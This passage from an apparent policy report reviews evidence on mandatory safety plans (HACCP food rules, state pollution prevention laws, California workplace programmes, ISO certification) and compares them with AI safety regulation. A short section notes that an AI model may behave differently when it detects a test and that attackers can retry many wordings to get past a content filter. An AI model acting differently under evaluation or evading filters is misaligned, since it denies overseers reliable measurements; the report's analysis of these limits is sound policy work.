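PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026) instead cites accidents reported to the Chemical Safety Board, which rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. Those with injuries or deaths rose from 60 to 89. The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry points out that the Board's data do not show how many of these accidents happened at sites in the EPA's programme. The EPA published its proposal after the rise, so the proposal cannot have caused it. The Board only began collecting these reports in 2020, so some of the increase may come from firms learning that they have to file them.

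The administration has also proposed eliminating the Board's $14 million annual budget, though Congress has so far kept funding it. Much of what the public knows about how BP's practice differed from its procedures comes from the Board's investigation.

### Approval, expert inspectors and the power to stop work

Britain's offshore regime differs from the American rules in three ways that are relevant to these failures. The regulator must approve the plan before work begins, its inspectors include specialists who can judge the engineering, and they can halt dangerous work themselves. Strict regimes in other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, have the same features. The accident figures do not isolate the effect of any one of these features, so the case for them rests mostly on what investigators found after accidents.

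Advance approval puts the burden of proof on the operator. An offshore operator with a gap in its safety case cannot begin operating until it fills the gap, whereas at Texas City, OSHA would have had to find the missing reviews itself. Approval is less useful against a firm that writes a good plan and then ignores it. It also requires a reviewer with no stake in the outcome, which the Nimrod's safety case lacked.

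Expert inspectors matter because the worst failures are hard to see in the paperwork. An inspector who only asked for documents would have found permits at Piper Alpha and written procedures at Texas City. A specialist who watched a shift change or read the records of past start-ups might have noticed that workers were not following them.

A regulator with the power to stop work can act while a danger still exists. OSHA generally has to ask a court before it can shut down an imminently dangerous operation, and a plant can keep running for the months it takes a fine to arrive. Even a company the size of BP will take the threat of a shutdown seriously, because a week of lost output can cost more than a fine.

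The EU's AI law is closer to the British model than California's is, though neither requires advance approval. California's attorney general, much like OSHA at Texas City, can enforce a company's written commitments but has no routine way to find out whether the company is keeping them.

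## Did mandatory hazard plans make food safer?

Food became safer after some of the American laws that require hazard plans, but those laws also changed other things. *Salmonella* on most kinds of raw meat fell after a 1996 rule, and illness from juice fell after a 2001 rule. The evidence for seafood is weaker, since almost half of inspections found violations of the planning rules. Researchers can count contaminated carcasses far more easily than chemical disasters, so the food laws offer a better test of safety plans than chemical accident records do.

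### The seven principles

The food industry's method is called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A firm finds the steps in its process where it can stop a hazard, sets a limit for each step and keeps checking that it meets the limit. It controls the process because it cannot test enough of the product. Suppose one beef patty in 1,000 carries dangerous bacteria. A laboratory that tests 60 patties has only a

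1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 6 per cent

chance of finding a bad one.

*HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises the federal food agencies, sets out seven principles and applies several of them to a factory that makes frozen cooked beef patties.

1. **Analyse the hazards.** A team goes through the process from raw ingredients to the customer's kitchen and lists what could make people ill. *Salmonella* and dangerous strains of *E. coli* go on the list because undercooked ground beef has caused outbreaks. If the team misses a hazard, the plan will fail however carefully the workers follow it.
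2. **Find the critical control points.** These are the steps where a control is essential. For bacteria in the patties, the step is cooking.
3. **Set critical limits.** The team decides that every patty needs heat equivalent to 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. It bases this on how many bacteria raw patties may contain, how quickly heat kills them and which part of a patty warms up last.
4. **Monitor.** A trained worker measures the temperature of patties as they leave the oven, and signs and dates each reading. Continuous measurement is better where it is feasible.
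5. **Correct deviations.** The plan specifies in advance what to do if a reading is too low, and who is responsible.
6. **Verify.** Someone checks that workers follow the plan, and experts check that the plan would control the hazards if they did.
7. **Keep records.** The firm keeps its hazard analysis, the plan, the evidence behind the limits and the daily logs.

Say the worker takes a reading every half hour. The patties are at 158°F at 10:00 but only 149°F at 10:30. She stops the line and sets aside everything cooked since 10:00, because nobody knows when the temperature fell. A mechanic finds the conveyor belt running too fast, which gives the patties too little time in the oven. The factory then cooks the patties again or destroys them, and writes down what it did.

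An inspector who arrives a month later can read the 149°F entry, the mechanic's note and the record of what happened to the patties. She can also measure a patty's temperature herself. If the log showed exactly 155°F every half hour for a year, she would have good reason to suspect someone had made it up.

Laboratory evidence supports the limit. A common target is a "5D" reduction, which leaves one bacterium alive for every 100,000 that went into the oven. If each patty started with 1,000 *Salmonella*, about one patty in 100 would still contain a live bacterium. A factory can also set limits on the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt and the thickness of the patties, if it has shown that these together produce the required heat.

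### From space food to federal law

NASA scientists pioneered the method to keep astronauts' food safe. Food companies were using it before any law required them to, according to the Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2015).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required seafood processors to have hazard plans under a rule published in 1995 and enforced from December 1997. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Department of Agriculture's meat inspection agency, issued its rule for meat and poultry in 1996. Large plants had to comply from January 1998, small ones from January 1999 and very small ones from January 2000.

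The next rule covered juice. Buzby and Crutchfield trace it to outbreaks from contaminated juice, particularly one of *E. coli* in 1996. The FDA announced its plans for the rule in August 1997 and issued it, as *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001), more than three years later. Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone* gives the deadlines as January 2002 for most businesses, 2003 for small ones and 2004 for very small ones.

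Congress extended the approach to most other food in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, though meat, seafood and juice kept their own rules. The main rule under the act requires food factories to analyse their hazards and adopt "preventive controls", which can include measures that aren't tied to a single critical step, such as keeping allergens out of the wrong product or checking suppliers. The FDA analysed the rule's costs and benefits in its *FSMA Final Rulemaking for Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis*.

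### Seafood plants and their inspectors

The seafood rule is the closest of these laws to a pure duty to plan. Using the FDA's inspection records, Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Was It Something I Ate?*, found that the threat of an inspection made plants comply with the older cleanliness rules, but they found no such effect for the hazard plans. Plants that complied with the planning rules were also no more likely to comply with the cleanliness rules later, although the FDA had expected the two to reinforce each other.

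Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2005), in a working paper with the same title, used 14,255 observations from 4,443 American plants, from the start of the programme to June 2002. The FDA meant to visit each plant every year, but 80 per cent of plants had four inspections or fewer in more than four years. Of the plants that needed a plan, only 65 per cent had one in the first year, rising to 84 per cent by the fifth.

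Inspectors found at least one breach of the planning rules in 46 per cent of visits. In about one visit in six, a plant's cleaning records did not match the conditions the inspector saw.

The FDA gave plants little reason to fix their plans. After an inspector found a breach of the planning rules, the wait for the next inspection was about 10 per cent longer than it would otherwise have been, and 16 per cent longer if the plant had no plan at all when it needed one. The published version found some sign that the FDA concentrated on riskier products, but none that it concentrated on plants with bad records. In 2001 Congress's audit office also complained that too many inspections consisted only of reading documents, because the plant was not processing the relevant product that day.

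The plans may still have made seafood safer. The study measured compliance, not contamination or illness, and it had no data from before the rule. It also covers years in which inspectors and firms were still learning the method. Inspectors found a breach of the planning rules in 54 per cent of inspections in 1998 and 41 per cent in 2001, but the working paper reports little evidence of a trend after allowing for differences between plants.

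### Illness from juice

The juice rule has the best evidence of a health benefit. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used national data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. They estimate that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compare well with its costs.

They used a "difference-in-differences" method, which compares the change in the regulated group with the change in a group that the rule did not affect. Suppose illnesses from juice fell from 1,000 to 400 a year, while illnesses from comparable foods fell from 1,000 to 900. The method would credit the rule with

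(1,000 − 400) − (1,000 − 900) = 500

fewer illnesses. This removes changes that affected both groups, such as better reporting by hospitals. It is a stronger design than a simple comparison of before and after, but it assumes that illnesses from juice would otherwise have followed the same path as the others. One large outbreak can sicken hundreds of people, so a few bad years before the rule could also affect the estimate a good deal.

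In 1998 the FDA began to require warning labels on juice that producers had not pasteurised or otherwise treated. The labels came years before the planning duty, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden fall after 2002, but they may have contributed to a gradual one.

As well as a plan, the juice rule required processors to treat their juice to reduce the most relevant dangerous microbe 100,000-fold, the same reduction as in the patty example. The study therefore measured the combined effect of a planning duty and a performance standard. Most processors could meet the standard with pasteurisation, a method already more than a century old.

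### *Salmonella* after the meat rule

The meat rule (FSIS, 1996) combined hazard plans with cleaning procedures and limits on *Salmonella*. *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) reproduces FSIS's test results for the following years. The table shows the percentage of samples that contained *Salmonella*.

| Product | Before the 1996 rule | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
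|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole young chickens | 20.0 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Pig carcasses | 8.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 23.2 |

Ground beef improved steadily, and by 2005 its rate was 85 per cent lower than before the rule. Whole chickens improved quickly and then lost most of the gain, though the plants processing them had hazard plans throughout.

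The agency warned against reading too much into such figures. According to FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003*, the early surveys gave more weight to plants that produced more meat, while the later results counted every sample equally. The agency also tested different plants each year. For ground beef, the change in weighting could exaggerate the improvement, because the smallest plants had the lowest rate of *Salmonella* in 2003. But even the large plants had *Salmonella* in only 2.7 per cent of their samples that year, so the improvement was probably real.

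Two of the agency's own scientists, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, combined information from several health agencies in a model and estimated that the programme had prevented about 190,000 illnesses from chicken, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP credited for reducing Salmonella cases from chicken* (2012). NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, reports that the estimate compares 2000 with 1995, and that the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56 per cent between those years. Like the study of chemical accidents, this one had no comparison group, and other changes could have made chicken cleaner.

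Chicken companies had already begun installing chlorine rinses and better washing equipment, partly because television coverage had frightened their customers. After *E. coli* in hamburgers killed several people, restaurant chains demanded stricter controls from their suppliers. FSIS had separately increased its testing of ground beef for that strain, and measures against it could have removed *Salmonella* too.

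### How much the plans contributed

Ollinger and Moore tried to separate the effect of required tasks from the effect of steps managers chose to take, such as buying equipment, training workers or signing safety contracts with customers. They compared 342 plants, using data mostly from 2000. They attribute about a third of the reduction in *Salmonella* to required tasks and two-thirds to managers' own decisions. In about a quarter of plants, required tasks accounted for at least half of the reduction.

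Their earlier article, *The Economic Forces Driving Food Safety Quality in Meat and Poultry* (Ollinger and Moore, 2008), put the split at 20 and 80 per cent. That figure is based on every factor improving by the same amount. In practice, most plants had taken two or fewer of the voluntary steps, so the required tasks mattered more.

The hazard plan accounts for only part of that third, because the required tasks also include cleaning and maintenance. By the 2009 report's estimates, improving every factor by 20 per cent would reduce *Salmonella* in chicken, pork and ground beef by about 50 per cent on average. Better compliance with hazard plans would account for 3.5 percentage points of that reduction, and better cleaning and maintenance for 6.5 points. These estimates are rough, and some are not statistically significant.

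The researchers also could not test whether planning laws work, because every plant in the study had to have a plan. They could only compare plants that followed their plans well with plants that followed them badly. And some of the decisions described as the managers' own were responses to the *Salmonella* limits in the same rule, although a court later weakened those limits by ruling in favour of a company called Supreme Beef.

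Nearly half of the reduction from managers' decisions came from contracts in which a major buyer offered better prices or guaranteed purchases in return for safer meat. *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) similarly describes federal rules as setting a minimum standard, which such contracts raise.

Later changes in *Salmonella* contamination of chicken support this view. FSIS began rating plants by their *Salmonella* results in 2006, and in March 2008 it began publishing the names of plants with mediocre or poor results. Ollinger, Bovay and colleagues (2015), in *Food-safety test performance and public disclosure*, credit the publicity with a substantial fall in *Salmonella* between 2008 and 2010. According to Food Safety News' *Data driven information helped reduce Salmonella on chicken* (2017), the share of contaminated samples fell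 by about 30 per cent from 2006 to 2008 and by about 60 per cent from 2006 to 2010. Some of the fall may therefore have come before the agency named any plants. But plants had needed hazard plans since the 1990s, so the planning duty alone cannot explain why they improved when they did.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. Minor and Parrett counted illnesses, Ollinger and his colleagues counted contaminated samples, and Alberini and her colleagues counted breaches of the rules. A plant can sell safe or contaminated food whether or not it follows the rules on record-keeping.

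The laws also differ in how much government checking accompanied the plans. Meat plants have federal inspectors in the building every working day and cannot sell across state lines without them. Government laboratories also routinely tested the plants' products against a limit. A seafood plant might go more than a year without seeing an inspector, and the FDA had no similar testing programme. The meat rule may have worked better because officials could see whether the plans were working, but no study has compared meat plants that had plans with similar plants that had only inspectors and tests.

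FSIS introduced the rule in stages, so small plants still waiting for it could have served as a comparison group for plants already covered. However, the agency began most of its testing of each group only when the rule took effect for that group, which left few results from plants that did not yet need a plan.

A third difference is whether the firm has a reliable way to remove the hazard. A juice company can pasteurise its product, but a chicken slaughterhouse sells raw meat, so it can wash and chill the carcasses but must leave the cooking to the customer. This may partly explain why the gains in chicken did not last, though beef plants also sell raw meat and kept theirs.

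### A cooking temperature and an AI safeguard

An AI safety plan has much the same outline as a HACCP plan, but developers know far less about how well their safeguards work.

Food scientists know which bacteria live in raw beef and how they make people ill, whereas an AI developer may discover what its model can do only after training it, or after customers have found a use that nobody had tested.

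*The control.* Heat kills *Salmonella* in every patty that gets hot enough, and the bacteria cannot change their tactics during the shift. Attackers can. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts to obtain attack code, and an attacker tries 100 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

An AI developer can measure how often its filter works in a test, but nobody has established what success rate would make a serious attack acceptably unlikely. The cooking figure of 155°F for 16 seconds comes from experiments that link temperature and time to the number of surviving bacteria, and no comparable experiments link a score on a hacking test to the number of hospitals that attackers will shut down.

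A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. A developer can also monitor real conversations, but if the monitor misses an attack, the log won't show the failure the way a temperature log shows that food was undercooked.

The factory holds its patties until it knows they are safe. An AI company can likewise delay a release, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But it cannot retrieve attack code that a customer has already copied, or model weights it has published.

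A food inspector can compare a plant's records with limits that independent scientists have tested. Someone checking an AI developer's plan has much less outside evidence to use. Checks in the food industry can fail too, and private auditors have passed plants whose food later made people ill.

Some AI safeguards, like a food plant's oven, are easier for an inspector to test than others. For example, a developer could require two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, and have its computers block and record every other attempt. An inspector could try to copy the weights with one employee's password and check whether the attempt was blocked and recorded. The two-person rule would protect well against a single dishonest employee, but not against a customer who persuades the model to write attack code.

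## What do controlled studies of pollution and workplace planning laws show?

Laws that make factories plan how to pollute less seem to reduce pollution, at least for a few years. In the largest study, plants that had to write such plans cut their reported releases of toxic chemicals by about 30 per cent compared with plants elsewhere, but the difference had disappeared six years after the laws took effect. A study of workplace safety rules in California found that injuries fell only at firms that inspectors had caught failing to carry out specific safety duties. Both studies compared one group of firms with another, which the research on chemical accidents could not do.

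### Why a fall in pollution proves little

States that pass planning laws differ from states that don't. Their residents may care more about pollution, and their factories may face other pressures to clean up. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan examined trends at 11,353 American facilities from 1991 to 1997 in a paper for the EPA workshop volume *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Of the factors they tested, membership of conservation groups had the most influence on whether more plants in a state reduced toxic releases than increased them. States with many conservationists are presumably also more likely to pass planning laws, so in a simple comparison of states, the residents' influence could look like an effect of the law.

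Comparing the same states before and after a law can mislead too. In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) studied state programmes that help or press factories to prevent pollution. In states whose programmes began before 1990, average releases of chemicals not covered by the federal Clean Air Act were 69 per cent higher after the programmes began than before. But the data start in 1988, when many of these states already had programmes, so the "before" average comes from only 1,692 yearly plant records and the "after" average from 57,409. When Bui and Kapon followed each plant over time and allowed for national trends, they estimated that the programmes had reduced these releases by about 23 per cent.

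Researchers therefore compare the change at plants under a law with the change at plants elsewhere. The study of illness from juice made the same kind of comparison between foods. Following the same plants over time also removes the effect of anything about a plant that stays the same, such as its location. The method still fails if something else changed at the same time, such as when a state hired more inspectors in the year it passed its planning law. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, an article on federal air pollution rules, notes that earlier evaluators struggled to find enough data and to establish what would have happened without a rule.

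### Fourteen states that required plans

In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required large manufacturing plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Because the inventory covers plants in every US state, researchers can compare plants in states that require a plan with plants in states that don't.

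During the 1990s, fourteen states began requiring plants to write pollution prevention plans and file public reports on their progress. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow just over 31,000 plants inside and outside these states. It tested whether the planning laws led plants to release fewer pounds of toxic chemicals, do more to prevent pollution, or report fewer chemicals. According to Stavins and Miller's final report on the research project that included this study, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the analysis accounted for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, and differences between plants and between firms.

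Compared with the other plants, those that had to plan released about 30 per cent less than they otherwise would have. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste, for instance by cleaning metal parts with water instead of a solvent. This makes the result more credible, because a planning law is supposed to work by getting engineers to look for such changes.

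The study cannot separate the effect of writing a plan from that of reporting progress publicly. Stavins and Miller think the reports helped by letting people compare plants in the same industry. But disclosure alone may not be enough. In another part of the project, chlorine plants that had to report to the federal inventory were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology. California's AI law also combines planning with publication, but AI developers have no common measure, like pounds of chemicals, that would let outsiders compare them.

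The effect did not last. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a review of regulatory methods, reports that Bennear found no remaining difference between the two groups once the laws had been in force for six years. One possible reason is that plants made the cheapest improvements first. A plant might find a leaking valve and a reusable solvent while writing its first plan, then find little left to improve when writing the next. Staff may also have stopped taking the planning seriously, or plants in other states may have caught up.

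If the other plants caught up, the laws brought forward a reduction that would have happened anyway, which is still worth something. A plant that released 30,000 pounds less in each of six years would have kept 180,000 pounds out of the environment, though the real total was probably smaller because the gap likely narrowed gradually. If staff instead lost interest, regulators would need to keep the plans useful, for example by inspecting them.

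### When a plant stops reporting

Plants report a chemical to the inventory only if they use enough of it. The threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical they manufacture or process, and 10,000 pounds for one they use in other ways. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent a year and releases 2,000 pounds of it. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it might still release about 1,900 pounds, but it no longer has to report them. In the inventory, its releases would appear to fall by 2,000 pounds, although they fell by only about 100.

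In another paper in the EPA volume, Bennear, then publishing as Lori Snyder, used data from Massachusetts to estimate the size of this error. The state's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which requires factories to write plans but not to carry them out, also makes them report how much of each chemical they *use*. About a third of the plants that stopped reporting a chemical answered an optional question on the reporting form about why they had stopped. Bennear used their answers, and how close each plant had been to the threshold, to predict which of the other plants were still using the chemical.

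She then estimated their missing releases under two extreme assumptions. The first was that a plant released nothing after it stopped reporting, and the second was that it released the same amount each year as in its last report. Under the second assumption, about 40 per cent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts was not a real reduction. When she sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the missing releases could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45 per cent of the time.

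This does not mean that 40 per cent of the effect in the 14-state study was false. The federal thresholds are the same in every state, so the error cancels out if plants with and without planning duties stop reporting at the same rate. But a planning law encourages plants to use less of the listed chemicals, so more of them may drop just below a threshold. Imagine 100 plants in a state with a planning law and 100 in a state without one, each releasing 2,000 pounds. If 20 plants in the first state and 5 in the second trim their use and stop reporting, reported releases will be

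160,000 pounds with the law and 190,000 without it,

a difference of 16 per cent. If each plant that stopped reporting still releases 1,900 pounds, the true totals are 198,000 and 199,500, which differ by less than 1 per cent.

Plants that drop below reporting thresholds report fewer chemicals. Bennear tested whether regulated plants reported fewer chemicals, and her main findings do not include a decrease, so the thresholds probably do not explain the whole result.

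The inventory has other weaknesses. It measures chemicals only by weight, so a plant that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a very poisonous one appears to have improved by 90 per cent. Plants also report their own figures, which are often estimates, and the EPA audits only a few plants each year.

The Massachusetts act is harder to evaluate than the group of 14 laws because it aims to reduce the use of toxic chemicals, while the federal inventory records only releases and transfers of waste. Stavins and Miller count just four states that also made plants disclose their chemical use, so researchers have few plants elsewhere for comparison. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* cites studies of state programmes in which firms found planning helpful for identifying cheap improvements, though a firm's opinion of its own planning is weaker evidence than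 a measured fall in pollution. Large firms in these studies seemed to gain more than small ones.

### Smaller effects, and none in some states

Bui and Kapon found a smaller effect than Bennear did. They followed 6,486 plants that reported to the inventory every year from 1988 to 2003, and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced releases by 11 to 15 per cent. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if each programme had begun a year or more earlier than it did, which makes it less likely that releases were already falling for some other reason.

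Their study does not contradict Bennear's, because it did not examine planning duties separately. The programmes it covered mostly offered advice, training or grants, or charged fees and penalties connected with reporting. They also found that the programmes had no significant effect in states that adopted them after 1990, apparently because plants there had already learned from plants in the same industry elsewhere. For example, a paint maker might hear at a trade fair how a competitor in another state had stopped wasting solvent, and copy the method before its own state offered any advice. This kind of learning could affect any comparison between states.

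If plants in Bennear's comparison group learned in this way, her estimate is too low, and the difference later disappeared partly because good practice spread. This is only a possibility, because free advice from a state agency is meant to spread, whereas many firms would rather keep their plans private, and Massachusetts lets them.

Kraft, Abel and Stephan found less support for planning laws. The ratio of plants that reduced their releases to plants that increased them was not significantly higher in states that required plants to plan and report. Their test is much cruder than Bennear's because it compares 50 states instead of following thousands of plants, and it could easily miss a moderate effect.

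Bui and Kapon also found that firms responded to officials' ability to check. Penalties for not reporting were associated with about 23 per cent lower reported releases overall, but had no significant effect on chemicals outside the Clean Air Act, which regulators could monitor less easily. In a later review, *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese describe the gains from flexible regulation in general, including planning laws, as "marginal and at times only potential" and ask whether they justify using it more.

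### Having a safety programme and carrying it out

Since 1991, California has required every employer to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program. Employers must tell workers about risks, train them, survey the workplace regularly, fix the hazards they find, and investigate injuries (EHS Today, *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*, 2012). The rule covers offices and shops as well as dangerous factories, so it applies to far more firms than the chemical safety rules do.

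The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012. John Mendeloff and his colleagues studied how injury rates changed after state inspectors cited a firm (formally accused it of a violation). At firms cited for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, rates fell by at least 20 per cent in the two years after the inspection, according to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*.

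The evaluation found evidence of a benefit only at firms cited for these specific failures (Medical Xpress, *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds*, 2012). Firms cited only for having no written programme did not show a similar improvement. The likely reason is that a warehouse can fix a missing document by copying a template and changing nothing else, but if an inspector finds that new forklift drivers have had no training, the warehouse has to train them.

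Fear of the fine is a less likely explanation, since penalties for violating the rule averaged $125, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012). Mendeloff called the overall safety effects "real, but not very large". A 20 per cent fall at the firms with specific citations is compatible with that, because the rule applies to every employer and only those firms improved.

The comparison has a weakness, because inspectors often visit a firm after an accident. Suppose a firm usually has 10 injuries a year, but an inspector visits after a bad year with 15. If the firm has 10 the next year, injuries will have fallen by a third even if the inspector achieved nothing. Comparing firms cited for different violations removes some of this error, since inspectors visited all of them. But an inspector investigating an accident may be especially likely to notice poor training, so some of the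 error could remain.

A second Californian study avoids the problem. The state randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, so researchers could compare them with similar workplaces it did not choose. Capital & Main reports that injury claims at the inspected workplaces were 9.4 per cent lower over the next four years, and the cost of compensating injured workers was 26 per cent lower. The study measured the effect of inspections in general, not of safety programmes. However, the state required every workplace in both groups to have a programme, so the difference shows what inspections can add to that requirement.

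### Which firms keep their promises

A regulator also needs to know which firms will keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Both findings would make sense if managers who volunteer sincerely want to obey the law and close supervision keeps that desire from fading. But better-run firms may also volunteer more readily, which would partly explain the findings, so the absence of a threat may not itself have improved anyone's behaviour.

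Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. An earlier paper by the same researchers, summarised in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, similarly found that self-policing could help firms with good records but was unlikely to improve those with a history of violations. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

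These were voluntary promises, whereas a planning law also covers firms that would not have volunteered. Firms may therefore follow compulsory plans less often, unless the law also brings closer supervision. A regulator with few inspectors would do best to send them first to firms with bad records, which the agency that inspected American seafood plants did not do.

### What the pattern supports

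| Study | Law or programme | Comparison | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear | Plans and public progress reports in 14 states | Plants in other states | About 30% lower toxic releases | Gone after six years |
| Bui and Kapon | State help, fees and penalties to prevent pollution | The same plants over time, in states that started at different dates | 11–15% lower releases; no significant effect in late-adopting states | Average for 1988–2003 |
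| RAND | California's workplace safety programmes | Firms cited for specific failures and other firms | At least 20% fewer injuries after specific citations | Measured for two years |
| Randomised inspections | Workplace inspections in California | Similar workplaces not chosen for inspection | 9.4% fewer injury claims | Measured for four years |
| Short and Toffel | Voluntary promises by facilities under the Clean Air Act | Facilities with different records and levels of supervision | Poor compliers less likely to keep promises | Data from 1993–2003 |

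Together, the studies support requiring plans when firms have overlooked cheap improvements, and checking afterwards that firms carry out the plans. A related conclusion from the theoretical part of Stavins and Miller's project is that planning laws work best where more planning effort reliably reduces the risk. An engineer who looks for wasted solvent will often find some, and using less of it saves the plant money, but an AI developer who looks for safety problems can't count on finding them or on saving money by fixing them.

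Researchers will find it hard to study the AI laws in the same way. Bennear could compare plants in different states, but California, New York and Illinois regulate nearly the same few developers, which usually sell the same models everywhere. Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold would involve too few companies to reveal much.

Legislatures can make evaluation easier by deciding in advance what to measure. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, build benchmarks and indicators into new rules. For industries where disasters are rare, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggest collecting data on near misses. They caution that near misses may not track disaster risk closely enough to serve as a legal standard, but think the data could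 still help regulators judge whether a rule is working. California's AI law will produce little data on near misses, because it mostly requires incident reports only after harm has occurred.

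## What does a management system certificate prove, from ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001?

A management system certificate proves that an outside auditor found that a firm manages a risk the way a published standard describes. Certified firms often have better records on pollution and injuries than similar firms, partly because well-run firms are more likely to apply. Certification may also improve a firm, and one careful study found that it reduced workplace injuries by about a fifth. But the standards do not limit how much risk a firm can take, so an AI developer could hold a certificate and still sell a dangerous model.

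### Plan, do, check, correct

The best-known of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It published ISO 14001, on environmental management, in 1996. By 2000 it was the dominant standard of its kind worldwide, according to the Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000). ISO 45001, on workplace safety, builds on an older standard called OHSAS 18001. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, on AI, in December 2023.

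All of these standards rely on a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Suppose a paint factory adopts ISO 14001. It identifies solvent fumes as its main problem and aims to cut them by 5 per cent in a year. It fits lids to its mixing tanks and trains workers to close them. After six months it measures the fumes and finds they have fallen by only 2 per cent. The night shift has been leaving the heavy lids open, so the factory buys lighter ones. The following year it sets a new target.

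The factory chose that target itself. It must commit to obeying the law, but it could still meet the standard while releasing far more solvent than a competitor. Potoski and Prakash, in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?*, describe ISO 14001 as a voluntary system based on process instead of outcomes. It resembles management-based regulation, except that no law requires the firm to take part.

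### Who checks, and who pays

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A firm that wants a certificate hires a certification body, such as BSI in Britain or Bureau Veritas in France, to audit it. A national accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. A firm can follow a standard without getting a certificate. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that more than 15,000 organisations had registered under ISO 14001 and that many more had based their systems on it without registering.

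The firm pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. Standards bodies earn money by selling copies of the standards, and BSI is both Britain's national standards body and a certifier. Certifiers, accreditation bodies and standards bodies therefore all earn more when more firms seek certificates. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival, and experiments in other industries have found that depending on clients for income in this way can change what auditors report. The accreditation body can suspend a careless certifier, but it checks only a sample of the certifier's work.

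*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017), a review of 94 studies, cites research from the early 2000s that described some certifiers in China as unscrupulous and profit-oriented. By 2013 China had more than 104,000 certified organisations, about a third of the world total, but few researchers had examined how well certifiers there did their job after that growth.

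### Do certified plants pollute less?

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of American plants in 2005. *Covenants with weak swords* compared emissions at more than 3,000 plants that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Plants with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than plants without one, even though the standard's weak monitoring and punishment might have let plants adopt it and then do nothing. The other study (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covered nearly 3,700 plants and found that certified plants obeyed air pollution law better than they would have without adopting the standard.

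A simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants could not have supported either conclusion, because a plant that already obeys the law can get a certificate with less work. Potoski and Prakash therefore adjusted for each plant's past compliance and used statistical methods to correct for other differences between plants that joined and those that did not. These corrections cannot rule out every other cause, such as a better environmental manager arriving in the same year as the certificate.

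The bias can also make certification look less effective than it is. Nemati (2019) points out that heavy polluters may seek certificates to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. Certified plants could then look dirtier than others even if the standard helped them. Very clean plants, meanwhile, may have little left to improve.

Across the literature, the results depend on what researchers measured:

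| Outcome | Studies | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 14 | 100% |
| Energy and resource use | 13 | 92% |
| Image and relations with outsiders | 22 | 91% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water pollution | 6 | 33% |

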